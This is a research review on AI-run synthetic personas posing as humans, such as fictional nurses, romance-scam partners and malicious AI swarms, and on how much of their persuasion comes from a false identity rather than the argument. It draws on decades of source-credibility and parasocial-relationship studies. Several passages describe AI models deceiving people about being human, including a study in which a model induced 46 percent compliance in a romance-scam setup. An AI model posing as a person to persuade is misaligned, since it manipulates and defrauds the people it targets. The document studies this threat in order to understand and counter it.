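# AI-run personas and the persuasive power of a trusted messenger

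## What a synthetic trusted persona is and how a messenger's effect is measured

A synthetic persona is an identity presented to the public as a person or character, with an AI system producing its words and often its face and voice. It may be an Instagram influencer, a regular in a political forum or a match on a dating app. People trust such a persona when they give its statements weight because of who they think it is, such as a nurse, a fellow veteran or a woman they have been writing to for a month. Psychologists have measured the influence of a messenger's reputation since the early 1950s, mostly with real institutions or with characters invented for a single session. Language models now let one operator run many invented messengers for months and have them reply to people.

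When a persona changes someone's mind, some of the change may come from its supposed identity and some from its argument, which the same AI system could have made under its own name. If most of the change comes from the identity, the false identity is the main danger and exposing it should help, but if most comes from the argument, an honest label will change little.

An openly labelled chatbot falls outside the definition, even if it has a name and a friendly manner, because its users know they are talking to software. European Union law has required AI systems to disclose this since 2 August 2026, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). People can still trust a labelled chatbot and be persuaded by it. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults talk with an AI assistant once a week for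 four weeks about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. Any trust these people felt was towards a machine, and they had no human life story to base it on.

A simple spam bot lacks a life story for a different reason. It works by volume, so nobody needs to believe in it. Older campaigns of coordinated inauthentic behaviour (accounts that work together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected) relied on repetition and rigid scripts to push a post up the rankings, and detectors caught them because the accounts behaved too much alike. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these campaigns with AI-run accounts that keep a lasting identity and memory, vary their wording and adapt to replies.

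The line between synthetic personas and ordinary people who use AI is less clear. TechSpot's *Instagram is making it harder for AI-generated personas to pass themselves off* (2026) describes a new "AI-generated profile" label for accounts that feature an AI-generated person. The label does not apply to human creators who use AI tools in their work. But an account with no pictures, whose AI-written posts describe twenty years on a hospital ward, would still be a synthetic persona.

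### Three ways to gain trust

The easiest way to make a persona seem trustworthy is to have it claim a credential, a group membership or a life experience. One line in a profile is enough, and strangers can seldom check it. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on African democracies, describes a fuller version, in which an operator combines cues so that the persona looks like a member of the reader's own ethnic, religious or regional group. The paper suggests that a message from "someone like me" would have the most influence in divided societies where people trust those they know more than they trust institutions. This is a scenario with no measured effect to support it, and the paper also expects that effective campaigns will still need people with local ties.

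Impersonation is the use of a real person's name, face or voice without consent. The operator doesn't need to invent a backstory because the real person has already earned people's trust. The weakness of impersonation, which an invented persona such as a fictional nurse doesn't share, is that the real person can deny involvement.

The slow way to gain trust is to build a relationship. Followers of media figures often come to feel that they know someone who does not know them, which researchers call a parasocial relationship. A chat partner can build a stronger bond because it replies. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested this for romance scams, in which criminals court a victim for weeks before proposing a fraudulent investment. For seven days, 22 participants exchanged messages with a human operator and a language model set up to text like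 a human, believing both were people. Participants trusted the model more, and 46 percent complied with its request, compared with 18 percent for the human. Those percentages are rough because the sample was small, but neither partner was presented as an AI, so the gap must have come from how each of them conversed.

In practice, operators mix these methods. A survivor of a scam compound in Myanmar told Gressel and colleagues about playing a prosperous woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The job was a deliberate choice, because most men would not ask about it and it made the woman seem not to need their money. The claimed identity started the conversation and limited suspicion while the relationship grew.

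### Keeping the message fixed and changing the source

Researchers measure a messenger's effect by giving different groups the same message and changing only the name attached to it. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes an experiment in which participants read an invented news article about superfoods. Some saw it under the name of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s website, others under that of the tabloid *Bild*. Those who saw the more credible name, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, moved further towards the article's view. The experimenters varied source credibility, which consists of how expert and how trustworthy an audience judges a messenger to be.

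Random assignment makes such a comparison fair. Outside an experiment, people who read a trusted nurse's posts differ from those who read an anonymous account's. They may be older, for example, or already half convinced. When readers are randomly assigned to see one name or the other, these differences tend to even out between the groups, so a gap in their answers that is too large to be luck comes from the name.

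In an invented example, four large groups rate their support for a new vaccination rule from 0 to 100. The first group reads nothing and averages 50. The second reads an argument for the rule with no source named and averages 56. The third reads the same argument attributed to a trusted source and averages 59, and the fourth reads it attributed to a distrusted source and averages 54.

| Comparison | Points | What it measures |
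|---|---|---|
| Unnamed source against no message | 56 − 50 = 6 | Message effect |
| Trusted against unnamed source | 59 − 56 = 3 | Gain from trust |
| Distrusted against unnamed source | 54 − 56 = −2 | Loss from distrust |
| Trusted against distrusted source | 59 − 54 = 5 | Source effect, best case against worst |
| Trusted source against no message | 59 − 50 = 9 | Message and trusted messenger together |

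The share of persuasion attributed to a trusted messenger depends on the source used for comparison. The message moved people 9 points when it came from a trusted source, 6 when the source was unnamed, and 4 when it came from a distrusted source. The trusted messenger therefore accounts for 3 of the 9 points, or a third, compared with the unnamed source, and 5 points, or 56 percent, compared with the distrusted one. A share is not meaningful for the distrusted messenger, because it reduced the message's effect by 2 points compared with the unnamed source.

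Suppose a fifth group learns only that the trusted source favours the rule, with no argument given, and averages 57. Identity alone then raises the average by 7 points, although adding it to the argument raised it by only 3. The effects of identity and argument overlap, because people already moved by the argument have less room to move further. Each therefore gets a larger share of the combined effect if the analyst counts it first.

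No single percentage can measure a messenger's effect, because the right comparison depends on the decision at hand. A platform deciding whether to delete a persona should compare its message with no message. If the platform is deciding whether to reveal the persona's true identity, it should compare the message under the false identity with the same message under the disclosed one, which is usually a much smaller difference.

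A message with no named source is an imperfect baseline, because readers guess who is speaking. *Does source credibility matter for point-of-decision prompts?*, which tested signs encouraging people in student residences to take the stairs, suggests this may have happened there. The residence office had approved the signs, so residents may have believed them whatever source they named. Many experiments omit this baseline. *The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) pooled 53 datasets that compared a credible source with a non-credible one, and only about a quarter included a group that read the message with no source. The rest cannot show how much of the difference came from trust in one source and how much from distrust of the other.

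### Standard deviations and equivalence tests

Researchers use different scales, so they convert their results into standard deviations (SDs), a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. If support for the vaccination rule has an SD of 20 points and the answers follow a bell curve, roughly two thirds of people fall within 20 points of the average. The 5-point gap between the trusted and the distrusted source is then 0.25 SD, and the 3-point gain from trust is 0.15 SD. Kumkale and colleagues found an average gap between credible and non-credible sources of 0.35 or 0.42 SD right after the message, depending on how they weighted the studies. On this scale that would be 7 or 8 points, which is large enough to notice in a group's average but not in any one person.

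A finding of "no significant difference" means that the data are compatible with no effect, but data from a small study may also be compatible with a large one. Suppose a small experiment estimates the gain from a trusted name at half a point, with a plausible range from −4 to +5. The true gain could be zero, or it could be larger than the 3 points that trust added in the invented example. An equivalence test is stricter. Researchers first state the smallest effect they would care about, say 2 points in either direction, and then test whether the data rule out effects that large or larger. A bigger experiment with the same estimate and a range from −0.6 to +1.6 would pass. Only a result like this supports the claim that the messenger's identity made no meaningful difference.

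### When the source should matter more

Most research on this point still draws on two theories from around 1980. In Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, people change their minds either by weighing the arguments (the central route) or by relying on a cue that takes little effort to use, such as the speaker's expertise or attractiveness (the peripheral route). The model predicts that source cues will matter most when people are unmotivated to think, because the outcome will not affect them, or unable to, because they are distracted or know little about the subject.

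Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes the same broad prediction but explains the shortcut differently. People learn rules of thumb from experience, such as "experts can usually be believed", and put in only as much effort as they need to feel confident enough. The source therefore matters more when a rule of thumb is enough to give them that confidence. Chaiken's two modes can also operate together, so a trusted name may bias the judgement of someone who reads every line. Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic Processing Can Bias Systematic Processing*, found that when a task seemed unimportant, the source's credibility alone determined people's attitudes, however strong or weak the arguments were. When the task seemed important and the arguments were ambiguous, credibility biased people's careful thinking about them.

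*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) reported the first direct test. Students read an interview in which a university administrator praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave either two or six arguments on a topic. Students who expected to discuss that topic later responded to the number of arguments and ignored whether he had praised or insulted undergraduates. Those who expected to discuss a different topic did the reverse.

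Six arguments can seem more convincing than two even to a reader who skips them all, so the number of arguments may itself have served as a cue. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, avoided this problem by varying the quality of the arguments and keeping their number at eight. Their 145 students heard a recording in favour of a compulsory final examination. They were told that it was based on a report either by a national commission under a Princeton professor or by a class at a local high school. Half believed the examination might start the next year, and half in ten years. Among students told ten years, attributing the report to the commission rather than the class raised support for the examination by 0.89 on a standardised scale when the arguments were weak and by 0.52 when they were strong. Among students who might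 have to sit the examination, the increases were only 0.20 and 0.03, while strong arguments raised support by more than 1 compared with weak ones.

Petty and colleagues also surveyed 18 students who heard no message. Measured against their answers, about half of the largest figure, 0.89, came from the high-school class lowering agreement. That drop was not statistically significant, and the survey took place two years after the main experiment, so it is only a hint that, as in the invented example, distrust causes part of what would look like an effect of trust in a two-group study. The near-zero source effect among the affected students also needs caution, because each group had fewer than twenty people and there was no equivalence test.

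A source's credibility matters less when people already have an opinion. In data pooled by Kumkale and colleagues, credible sources were more persuasive than non-credible ones by 0.75 standard deviations (SD) among people who had no attitude on the subject and knew little about it. That gap had shrunk to 0.35 SD when researchers asked again, on average about two weeks later. Among people with an existing attitude, the gap was 0.33 SD for those who knew little and 0.24 SD for those who knew a lot, a difference that chance could explain. This suggests that a synthetic doctor would gain more from the title when discussing an unfamiliar drug than when discussing abortion.

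Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) doubt that there are two separate routes to persuasion. In their view, a speaker's credentials and arguments are both evidence, and people use whichever they have the energy to process. Experimenters had usually given the credentials in one short line and the arguments at length, which made credentials look like a shortcut for people who weren't thinking hard. This objection matters for synthetic personas because their credentials may consist of hundreds of posts about a working life, and a follower who has read them all has thought hard about the source.

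Carrillo and colleagues apply the two-route theories to AI chat partners, where a fluent style, a confident tone and a human feel could each serve as a cue. Most of their participants kept their initial convictions over the four weeks. Those who reported more change tended to trust AI more, as the theories would suggest, but they also tended to enjoy effortful thinking, which fits better with following the arguments than with relying on cues. Correlations among self-reports cannot settle whether the arguments or the cues changed their minds.

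### Who sees the message in the first place

In all of these laboratory studies, the researchers made sure that participants received the message. Petty and colleagues played it over headphones, and Chaiken handed out a transcript and timed the reading. Forced exposure helps isolate how far people yield to a message they have taken in, but it skips the earlier step of getting them to take it in, where most messages fail. Online, the messenger's identity helps determine who is shown a post and who stops to read it.

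That step can matter more than everything in the table above. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 200 read a stranger's post and each moves 6 points, which raises the town's average by 0.12 points. If a trusted local figure posts the same text, 2,000 people read it and each moves 9 points, which raises the average by 1.8 points, fifteen times as much. An experiment with forced exposure would detect only the ratio of 9 to 6 and miss the tenfold difference in readers.

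Real audiences are harder to persuade, because people who follow a messenger often agree with them already. Russia's Internet Research Agency had a similar problem on Twitter in 2016. Schroeder and colleagues note that one percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

Platforms can also limit an account's audience because of its identity, before anyone judges what it posts. TechSpot reports that when Instagram detects an AI-generated profile without the label, it stops recommending the profile's posts to people who do not follow it. Schroeder and colleagues expect that if AI-written posts flood feeds, users and ranking algorithms will rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. If they are right, personas that already have a following would become more valuable.

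Freedom to ignore a message can also shrink the source effect. The signs in the student residences credited their advice either to a medical journal and a doctor or to Facebook and a student, and the source made no difference to how well they worked. One explanation the researchers offer is that residents walked past without noticing the name. In *Attitude confidence and source credibility in information foraging with social tags*, readers browsed freely through blog posts about a medical treatment, and the credibility of the sources had no effect on how they rated the treatment afterwards. To capture a source's effect on both attention and persuasion, an experimenter has to randomise who sends the message, leave people free to scroll past it, and then measure the opinions of everyone it could have reached, including those who never looked.

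## Experiments that attach different sources to the same message

Many experiments on source credibility still follow a design from Yale. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students in a history course a booklet of four articles on current controversies, each followed by the name of an author or periodical. Every article had two versions, one for a proposition and one against, that used the same facts. Either of the two possible authors could plausibly have written either version. Each student read two articles under names that students generally trusted and two under names they distrusted.

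Five days before the reading, the students answered what looked like a national opinion survey. It hid the relevant questions among unrelated ones and asked the students to rate a long list of sources. The senior experimenter then came as a guest lecturer and said he wanted live data for a talk on the psychology of communication, so the students had little reason to connect his booklet with the survey. He asked for their opinions again right after they read the booklet and, without warning, four weeks later.

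The table gives the share of students who rated each source trustworthy. Net change is the percentage of cases in which a student moved towards the article's position minus the percentage in which a student moved away from it.

| Topic | Trusted source | Distrusted source | Net change at once, trusted / distrusted | Net change after four weeks, trusted / distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling antihistamines without a prescription | *New England Journal of Biology and Medicine* (95%) | A mass-circulation picture magazine (6%) | 22.6 / 13.3 | 16.1 / 20.0 |
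| Whether an atomic submarine was practicable | Robert Oppenheimer (94%) | *Pravda* (1%) | 36.0 / 0.0 | 20.0 / 13.9 |
| Who was to blame for the steel shortage | *Bulletin of National Resources Planning Board* (81%) | An anti-labour newspaper columnist (17%) | 22.9 / −3.8 | 11.5 / 11.6 |
| Whether television would close cinemas | *Fortune* (89%) | A film-gossip columnist (21%) | 12.9 / 16.7 | 3.2 / 10.0 |
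| All four topics | | | 23.0 / 6.6 | 12.3 / 14.0 |

Right after the reading, the trusted sources were much more persuasive. The text on submarines produced a net opinion change of 36 percent when it was attributed to Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime atomic bomb laboratory, and none when it was attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. The exception was the text on cinemas, for which the gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune*. The students had rated the sources' general trustworthiness, so a columnist whom few of them trusted may still have seemed to know the film business.

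The names did not affect what the students learned from the articles, but they did affect how the students judged the reasoning. On a four-question quiz about each article, students averaged 3.4 correct answers under trusted names and 3.3 under distrusted ones. Among students who had not agreed with an article's position beforehand, 50 percent thought its conclusion was justified when the article carried a trusted name, compared with 37 percent when it carried a distrusted one.

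### Why the gap closed

Four weeks later, the trusted sources no longer had an advantage. Net change had fallen by 10.7 points for the trusted sources and risen by 7.4 points for the distrusted ones.

Hovland and Weiss concluded that people can stop rejecting an argument because of its source once thinking about the topic no longer brings that source to mind, even if they still remember who it was. They had first considered whether people forget who said something sooner than what was said, but this only partly fitted their data. More than half the students could still name the source after four weeks, even among those who had disagreed with a distrusted one.

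Kelman and Hovland tested that idea in 1953 by reminding some people of the source before asking for their opinions again. Kumkale and colleagues include the result in their pooled data. The gap between the credible and the non-credible source began at 0.35 SD in both groups. Three weeks later, it was 0.02 SD among the 96 people who got no reminder and 0.75 SD among the 90 who did. A synthetic persona whose name and face appear above every post gives followers that reminder each time, so their trust in it may fade much less than trust in a byline seen once.

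The rise for distrusted sources is the weaker half of the Yale result. Only 61 of the 223 students attended all three sessions, which left 122 readings for each kind of source, so a gain of 7.4 points amounts to nine cases. Hovland and Weiss had no group that read nothing, so they could not tell how much opinions would have changed without the reading. They were sure only that opinions had moved in different directions for the two kinds of source.

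### The sleeper effect and its conditions

Psychologists call a delayed rise in persuasion the sleeper effect. Hovland and two colleagues first noticed it during the Second World War, when an army propaganda film seemed to have changed soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. By the 1970s, so many attempts to reproduce it had failed that some reviewers advised their colleagues to assume it did not exist.

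*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled 72 data sets. Each included people who had received a persuasive message together with a reason to doubt it, usually a non-credible source and sometimes a disclaimer. Over an average of about two weeks, these people moved 0.08 SD further towards the message. People who had received no message moved by the same amount, so the rise alone is not evidence that the message had a delayed effect. The pooled data do support a relative sleeper effect. Over the same period, agreement fell by 0.21 to 0.23 SD among people who had read the message under a credible name, but did not fall among those with a reason to doubt it.

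An absolute sleeper effect, in which people given a reason to doubt a message become more persuaded over time while people who never saw it do not, appeared only under certain conditions. The arguments had to be convincing on their own, and the reason for doubt had to come after the message and be strong enough to cancel its effect at first. In the 26 data sets that allowed a check, persuasion later rose more when the initial effect had been closer to zero. People also had to be able and motivated to think about the arguments, because they had seen them more than once, knew the subject or had a stake in it.

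In an experiment that Pratkanis and colleagues published in 1988, people read a case against the four-day working week along with statements discrediting it. When the discrediting statements came last, agreement later rose by 0.23 SD for a short version of the text and 0.30 SD for a long one. When they came first, agreement fell by 0.08 SD. Pratkanis and colleagues explained that the effect of whatever people read first tends to wear off more slowly than the effect of what they read later.

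Someone who reads a synthetic persona's posts for months and then learns that it was invented receives the reason for doubt last, after repeated exposure to arguments on a subject they care about. In the experiments, doubt faded and the argument kept its influence under those conditions. None of the 72 data sets involved a persona or a months-long acquaintance, and most participants were American students, so it is only a prediction that a persona's followers would respond the same way. The prediction gives anyone who unmasks a persona a reason to measure the effect of the unmasking some weeks later as well as on the day.

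### How large the source effect usually is

*Source effects in communication and persuasion research* (Wilson and Sherrell, 1993) provides a widely used benchmark from marketing research. It found that changing the source accounted for an average of 9 percent of the variance in persuasion, a measure of how much people's answers differed from one another.

Nine percent sounds small, but it converts into a fairly large gap between groups. The first step is to take the square root, which gives the correlation between source and opinion:

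r = √0.09 = 0.30

For two groups of equal size, a standard formula turns the correlation into a difference in standard deviations:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.60 / √0.91 ≈ 0.63

The trusted source would lead the distrusted one by almost 13 points on the 0-to-100 scale from the earlier vaccination example, where one SD was 20 points.

This figure overestimates the typical effect because Wilson and Sherrell averaged only studies that reported significant findings. Suppose the true gap is 0.35 SD and many research teams each test it with 20 people per group. A result from a study that small is significant only if the observed gap exceeds about 0.64 SD, which would happen to about one team in five. The average across those teams would be at least 1.8 times the true effect, even if every team had worked honestly.

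Averaging percentages of variance adds a further upward bias. Squaring removes the minus sign, so a study in which the distrusted source was more persuasive still counts as a positive effect. Squaring also gives large effects extra weight. Correlations of 0.1 and 0.5 average 0.3, but the square root of their average explained variance is 0.36.

Kumkale and colleagues' 53 data sets, with 4,502 people, are a better guide because they were not required to show a significant effect on attitudes. The average effect was 0.35 to 0.42 SD, or only 3 or 4 percent of the variance. By the second measurement it had fallen to between 0.21 and 0.23 SD, or a little over 1 percent. These averages are still slightly generous because Kumkale and colleagues left out studies in which participants did not see one source as more credible than the other. The averages therefore describe the effect of a credential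 only once people have recognized it.

Distrust probably accounts for much of that gap. Kumkale and Albarracín found that messages from credible sources were not detectably more persuasive than messages that named no source. They presume that readers took the unnamed source to be credible. That is plausible when a researcher hands out the text in a classroom, but may be less so when an anonymous account joins a political argument. The studies were also small, so they cannot rule out a modest gain. But if the pattern holds online, an invented nurse's credential would do more to keep readers from dismissing her than to make a sound argument more persuasive.

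### Unfamiliar issues and entrenched ones

Researchers disagreed about whether the two-route theories apply to people who already have an opinion. Some argued that people use the source as a shortcut only when first forming an opinion, while Petty and his colleagues argued that an existing opinion should make no difference. Kumkale and colleagues sorted their studies to test the two views.

| Audience | Gap between credible and non-credible source at once (SD) | Gap at the later measurement (SD) |
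|---|---|---|
| No prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Among people with no attitude, knowing more about the subject cut the source effect from 0.75 to 0.46 SD, a statistically significant difference. The effect was also smaller after several readings of the message (0.53 SD) than after one (0.78 SD), but this difference fell just short of significance. Among people who already had an attitude, personal stakes, like knowledge, made little difference. The source effect was 0.31 SD on issues of little consequence to them and 0.33 SD on issues that affected them directly.

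The last pair of numbers is hard to reconcile with the examination study by Petty and colleagues, in which students who might have to sit the examination largely ignored the source. That experiment is the better test of cause and effect because it used random assignment. The pooled comparison is between studies that differ in topic and arguments, and coders inferred from each topic whether people were likely to have an attitude. Even so, ten data sets with high stakes showed no sign that caring about an entrenched issue makes people indifferent to who is speaking.

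The largest effects also faded fastest. Where people had neither an attitude nor much knowledge, the gap shrank by 0.39 SD, while persuasion by messages with no named source fell by only 0.07 SD. This is consistent with people using the credential as a stopgap. On an obscure ballot measure or a border dispute in a distant country, a false expert would therefore gain most by speaking shortly before people decide. Timing would matter less on an entrenched issue such as gun control, because the credential adds less to begin with.

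### Party leaders and unfamiliar news outlets

Party leaders have a claim on readers' loyalty that journals and physicists lack. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* reviews studies which found that people adjust their opinions to match their party. In a 2019 study by Hill and Huber, for example, people who learned how each party had voted in Congress moved closer to their own side. The paper also cites a 2015 study by Mullinix, on issue importance and polarisation, as a reason to think such cues sometimes have little effect.

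Many political scientists believed that loyalty also makes people unreceptive to arguments from the other side. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested this with 48 messages on 24 policy issues, surveying more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for their own party's candidate, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, in 2020. On each issue, people saw their leader's position, an argument against that position, both, or neither, as two of the researchers explain in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*. For instance, some Trump voters read that a 2014 Senate report had found that waterboarding rarely produced reliable intelligence, and some of them also learned that Trump had endorsed such techniques.

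People moved towards their leader's position when they learned what it was, and away from it when they were given an argument against it. The argument was about as persuasive whether or not people knew that their leader disagreed with it. This held across issues, demographic groups and different kinds of cue. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reproduced the main results, which held up under several further checks.

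In this experiment, identity and argument seemed to have separate effects that added together. That counts against the idea that a trusted persona could stop opposing evidence from persuading its followers just by taking a side. The experiment doesn't show whether an argument is more persuasive when the leader delivers it, because Trump's and Biden's names were used only to counter a message that somebody else had written.

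Peterson and Allamong (2022), in *The Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion*, compared unknown and established news outlets in two large survey experiments with local and foreign sources. People preferred to avoid outlets they had never heard of. Once they had read the coverage, however, the unknown outlets shifted their opinions about as much as established ones did on the same topics.

The result fits the finding that adding a credible name to an unsourced message makes it little more persuasive. Readers seem to assume that an unknown source is credible, while many already like or dislike a famous outlet. If so, a new persona would need a reputation mainly to get people to read its posts. An operator who can reach people in other ways, such as paid promotion or replies in a busy thread, could do without much of that reputation.

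### Doctors, friends and influencers in health messages

Health researchers have tested messengers with more obvious credentials. *Communication Strategies to Promote COVID-19 Vaccination Intention* reviewed 61 quantitative studies and concluded that the source of a message influenced people's intentions more consistently than its framing. Experts and general practitioners stood out. But a tally of which strategies worked doesn't measure the size of their effects, so the review cannot show how many more people would get vaccinated because a doctor asked them.

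In *Who do we follow online*, a 2025 online experiment, researchers attributed health messages to various senders and asked people whether they intended to comply. Messages from a specific sender, such as a parent, friend, doctor or influencer, raised intended compliance by 13 to 17 percentage points compared with diffuse sources such as Wikipedia or an AI chatbot. Intended compliance was 11 to 16 points higher for messages from parents, friends and colleagues than for those from doctors, influencers and news agencies. People found those close to them more credible and felt less urge to resist being told what to do by them.

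The two results conflict less than they seem to. The experiment's professional category combines doctors with influencers and news agencies, so its average may understate how persuasive doctors are on their own. People shown the word "friend" could also think of a real friend they have known for years. An AI-run persona doesn't gain that shared history by being labeled a friend, so it would have to build it or impersonate someone who already has it.

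Both studies measured intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. The stair-sign test in *Does source credibility matter for point-of-decision prompts?* measured behaviour, and adding a doctor's name to the sign did not increase stair use. But taking the stairs is a much smaller decision than getting vaccinated or changing one's diet, so the result may not apply to those decisions.

### Expertise, trustworthiness and group membership

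People can judge a source's expertise and trustworthiness differently. They may think a drug company's chemist knows everything about a drug and still not believe what he says about it. *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* adds that people may agree with a source simply because they like it.

Expertise has the largest recorded effect. Wilson and Sherrell found that contrasting an expert with a non-expert explained 16 percent of the variance on average, equivalent to a correlation of 0.40 or a gap of about 0.87 SD. This figure is also inflated because it includes only significant findings, so the ranking of expertise is more certain than the size of its effect.

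Online readers often have to infer expertise from limited information. Ismagilova, Slade and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of characteristics of source credibility on consumer behaviour*, note that people judge a product reviewer's expertise by the number of reviews posted, their content and the reviewer's length of membership on the site. An AI system can supply the first two by writing many reviews, and an operator can get the third by waiting or buying an old account.

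The evidence for trustworthiness is less consistent than the evidence for expertise. Among the studies Ismagilova and colleagues list on whether people intended to buy a product, 11 found a significant positive link with the reviewer's expertise and one did not. For trustworthiness, ten found such a link and three did not. Their pooled analysis of 20 papers still found that both qualities mattered, as did similarity between reviewer and reader. Some of this evidence comes from surveys, where the effect may run in the other direction, because people who liked a review may then judge its author to be knowledgeable and honest.

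The Yale experiment suggests that trustworthiness matters most when readers distrust the source. *Pravda* presumably had access to people who understood submarines, but only 1 percent of the students trusted it, and its article had no immediate net effect. This would make a suspicious motive more damaging to a persona than weak credentials. A fictional nurse who is vague about her training may still persuade people, but if she seems to be selling something, they have a reason to discount everything she writes.

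Messengers can persuade members of their own group without having special expertise. Trump and Biden changed their voters' views on subjects as different as tariffs and assisted suicide, and friends were more persuasive than professionals on health. But neither comparison isolates the effect of shared membership, because party leaders are also famous and people already know their friends.

Local news provides a cleaner test. Peterson, Darr and colleagues (2025), in *Can Americans' Trust in Local News Be Trusted*, asked people about outlets they had never heard of and found that they trusted an outlet more when it carried a local cue, even with no record of accurate reporting to go on. In surveys about real outlets in their own communities, the same habit led people to trust some unreliable providers that signalled a local focus more than some high-quality sources that did not. These experiments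 measured trust, not changes of opinion, and the evidence from credible names suggests that extra trust does not always make a message more persuasive.

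## Research on attachment to media figures, influencers and AI companions

Most experiments on source effects attribute a single text to a named source. When a persona posts every day for a year, its followers can also form a one-sided, or parasocial, bond with it. Research on these bonds began with Donald Horton and Richard Wohl's 1956 essay on "intimacy at a distance" between broadcast performers and their audiences.

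Horton and Wohl wrote of parasocial interaction. For decades, researchers used that term almost interchangeably with "parasocial relationship", but they now distinguish the two. A parasocial interaction is the sense of give and take that viewers have while watching, such as when a presenter looks into the camera and seems to address them. A parasocial relationship continues between viewings. *Construct validation and measurement invariance of the Parasocial Relationships in Social Media survey* treats it as a lasting bond that the performer cannot return.

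The condition that a parasocial bond be one-sided is hard to apply online. Forster (2023), in *The Oxford Handbook of Parasocial Experiences*, asks whether a follower's bond is still parasocial once the creator likes a comment, and whether talking to a voice assistant counts. An AI-run persona makes the condition even harder to apply, because it can answer every follower even though the person they think they know doesn't exist.

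The questionnaires have problems too. *Research trends on parasocial interactions and relationships with media characters* (Schramm, Liebers and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 281 studies from 2016 to 2020, more than the previous sixty years had produced. The most popular instrument, the PSI Scale, appeared in 86 of them, although it does not properly distinguish an interaction from a relationship. Such scales ask, for example, whether the figure seems a "natural, down to earth person", which someone can say of a weather presenter without feeling any attachment. Several contributors to Forster's handbook complain that studies supposedly about parasocial bonds measured liking or similarity instead.

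Participants in these studies were mostly young and female. Of the studies that examined individuals, about a third had participants with an average age between 18 and 24, and 1.2 percent focused on older adults. The studies therefore provide little basis for predicting how a retired voter would respond to months of posts from an invented friend.

### How closeness could lower resistance

Researchers usually attribute parasocial bonds to seeing someone often, hearing personal things from them and finding them similar to oneself. *From anthropomorphism to prosocial intention* explains that repeated contact and a conversational manner produce feelings like those of a real exchange. The idea that self-disclosure matters comes from Altman and Taylor's 1973 social penetration theory, which holds that people grow closer as they tell each other about more parts of their lives and more private ones.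 On social media the creator does most of the telling, and *Unveiling the role of virtual streamer's interaction attributes* links streamers' self-disclosure and displays of emotion to stronger parasocial ties.

*Parasocial relationships with live streamers* (2024) surveyed 504 people in South Korea and 510 in the United States about how much they watched a streamer, whether they chatted or donated, and how far they shared the streamer's attitudes. Shared attitudes may make a viewer warm to a streamer, but an attached viewer may also adopt the streamer's attitudes or assume an agreement that isn't there. A single survey cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

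Attachment might make people easier to persuade by keeping them from looking for a motive. Marketing researchers use the term "persuasion knowledge" for people's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them and of how they are doing it. *Influencer marketing effectiveness* (Pan, Blut and colleagues, 2024) combined 1,531 effect sizes from 251 papers and found that followers who identified more with a creator showed less persuasion knowledge. Followers with more persuasion knowledge found the creator somewhat less credible. *COVID-19 messages in sponsored social media posts* notes that people usually see several of a creator's posts in a row, so a bond evoked by the first post could affect how they respond to the rest.

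However, noticing a sales pitch does not always make people resist it. In the same pooled data, disclosing that a brand had paid for a post was correlated with greater persuasion knowledge (0.36). Its correlations with attitude (−0.01), engagement such as likes and comments (0.01) and intention to buy (0.06) were indistinguishable from zero. If attachment works by making people less alert to persuasion, making them more alert should have a larger effect than this.

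### What 120 studies found

Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier (2020), in *Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships*, pooled 120 studies from four decades and found that parasocial relationships correlated strongly with persuasive outcomes, perceived similarity to the media figure, and identification with that figure. The relationships had no significant link to social deficiencies, contrary to the popular idea that they mainly substitute for missing friends. An operator would therefore have no particular reason to look for followers among isolated people.

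Tukachinsky and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between parasocial relationships and parasocial interactions, so they appear to be different experiences. Yet their links with persuasion did not differ. Taken at face value, this result means a vivid sense of contact during one video is associated with persuasion about as strongly as a long-standing bond is, so a persona might not need a year of posts to be persuasive. But the questionnaires behind this finding often blur the two experiences, which would also make their links with persuasion look alike.

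### The person or the post

In marketing studies, followers commonly rate the creator and the posts, then say how they feel about the product. The table lists some of the average correlations that Pan and colleagues calculated. "Identification" here means a sense of belonging among the creator's followers.

| What the study measured | Attitude | Engagement | Intention to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How informative the posts are | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
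| How enjoyable the posts are | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Identification with the creator | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| The creator's credibility | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| The creator's interaction with followers | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| The creator's follower count | 0.15 | 0.07 (not significant) | −0.28 (not significant) |

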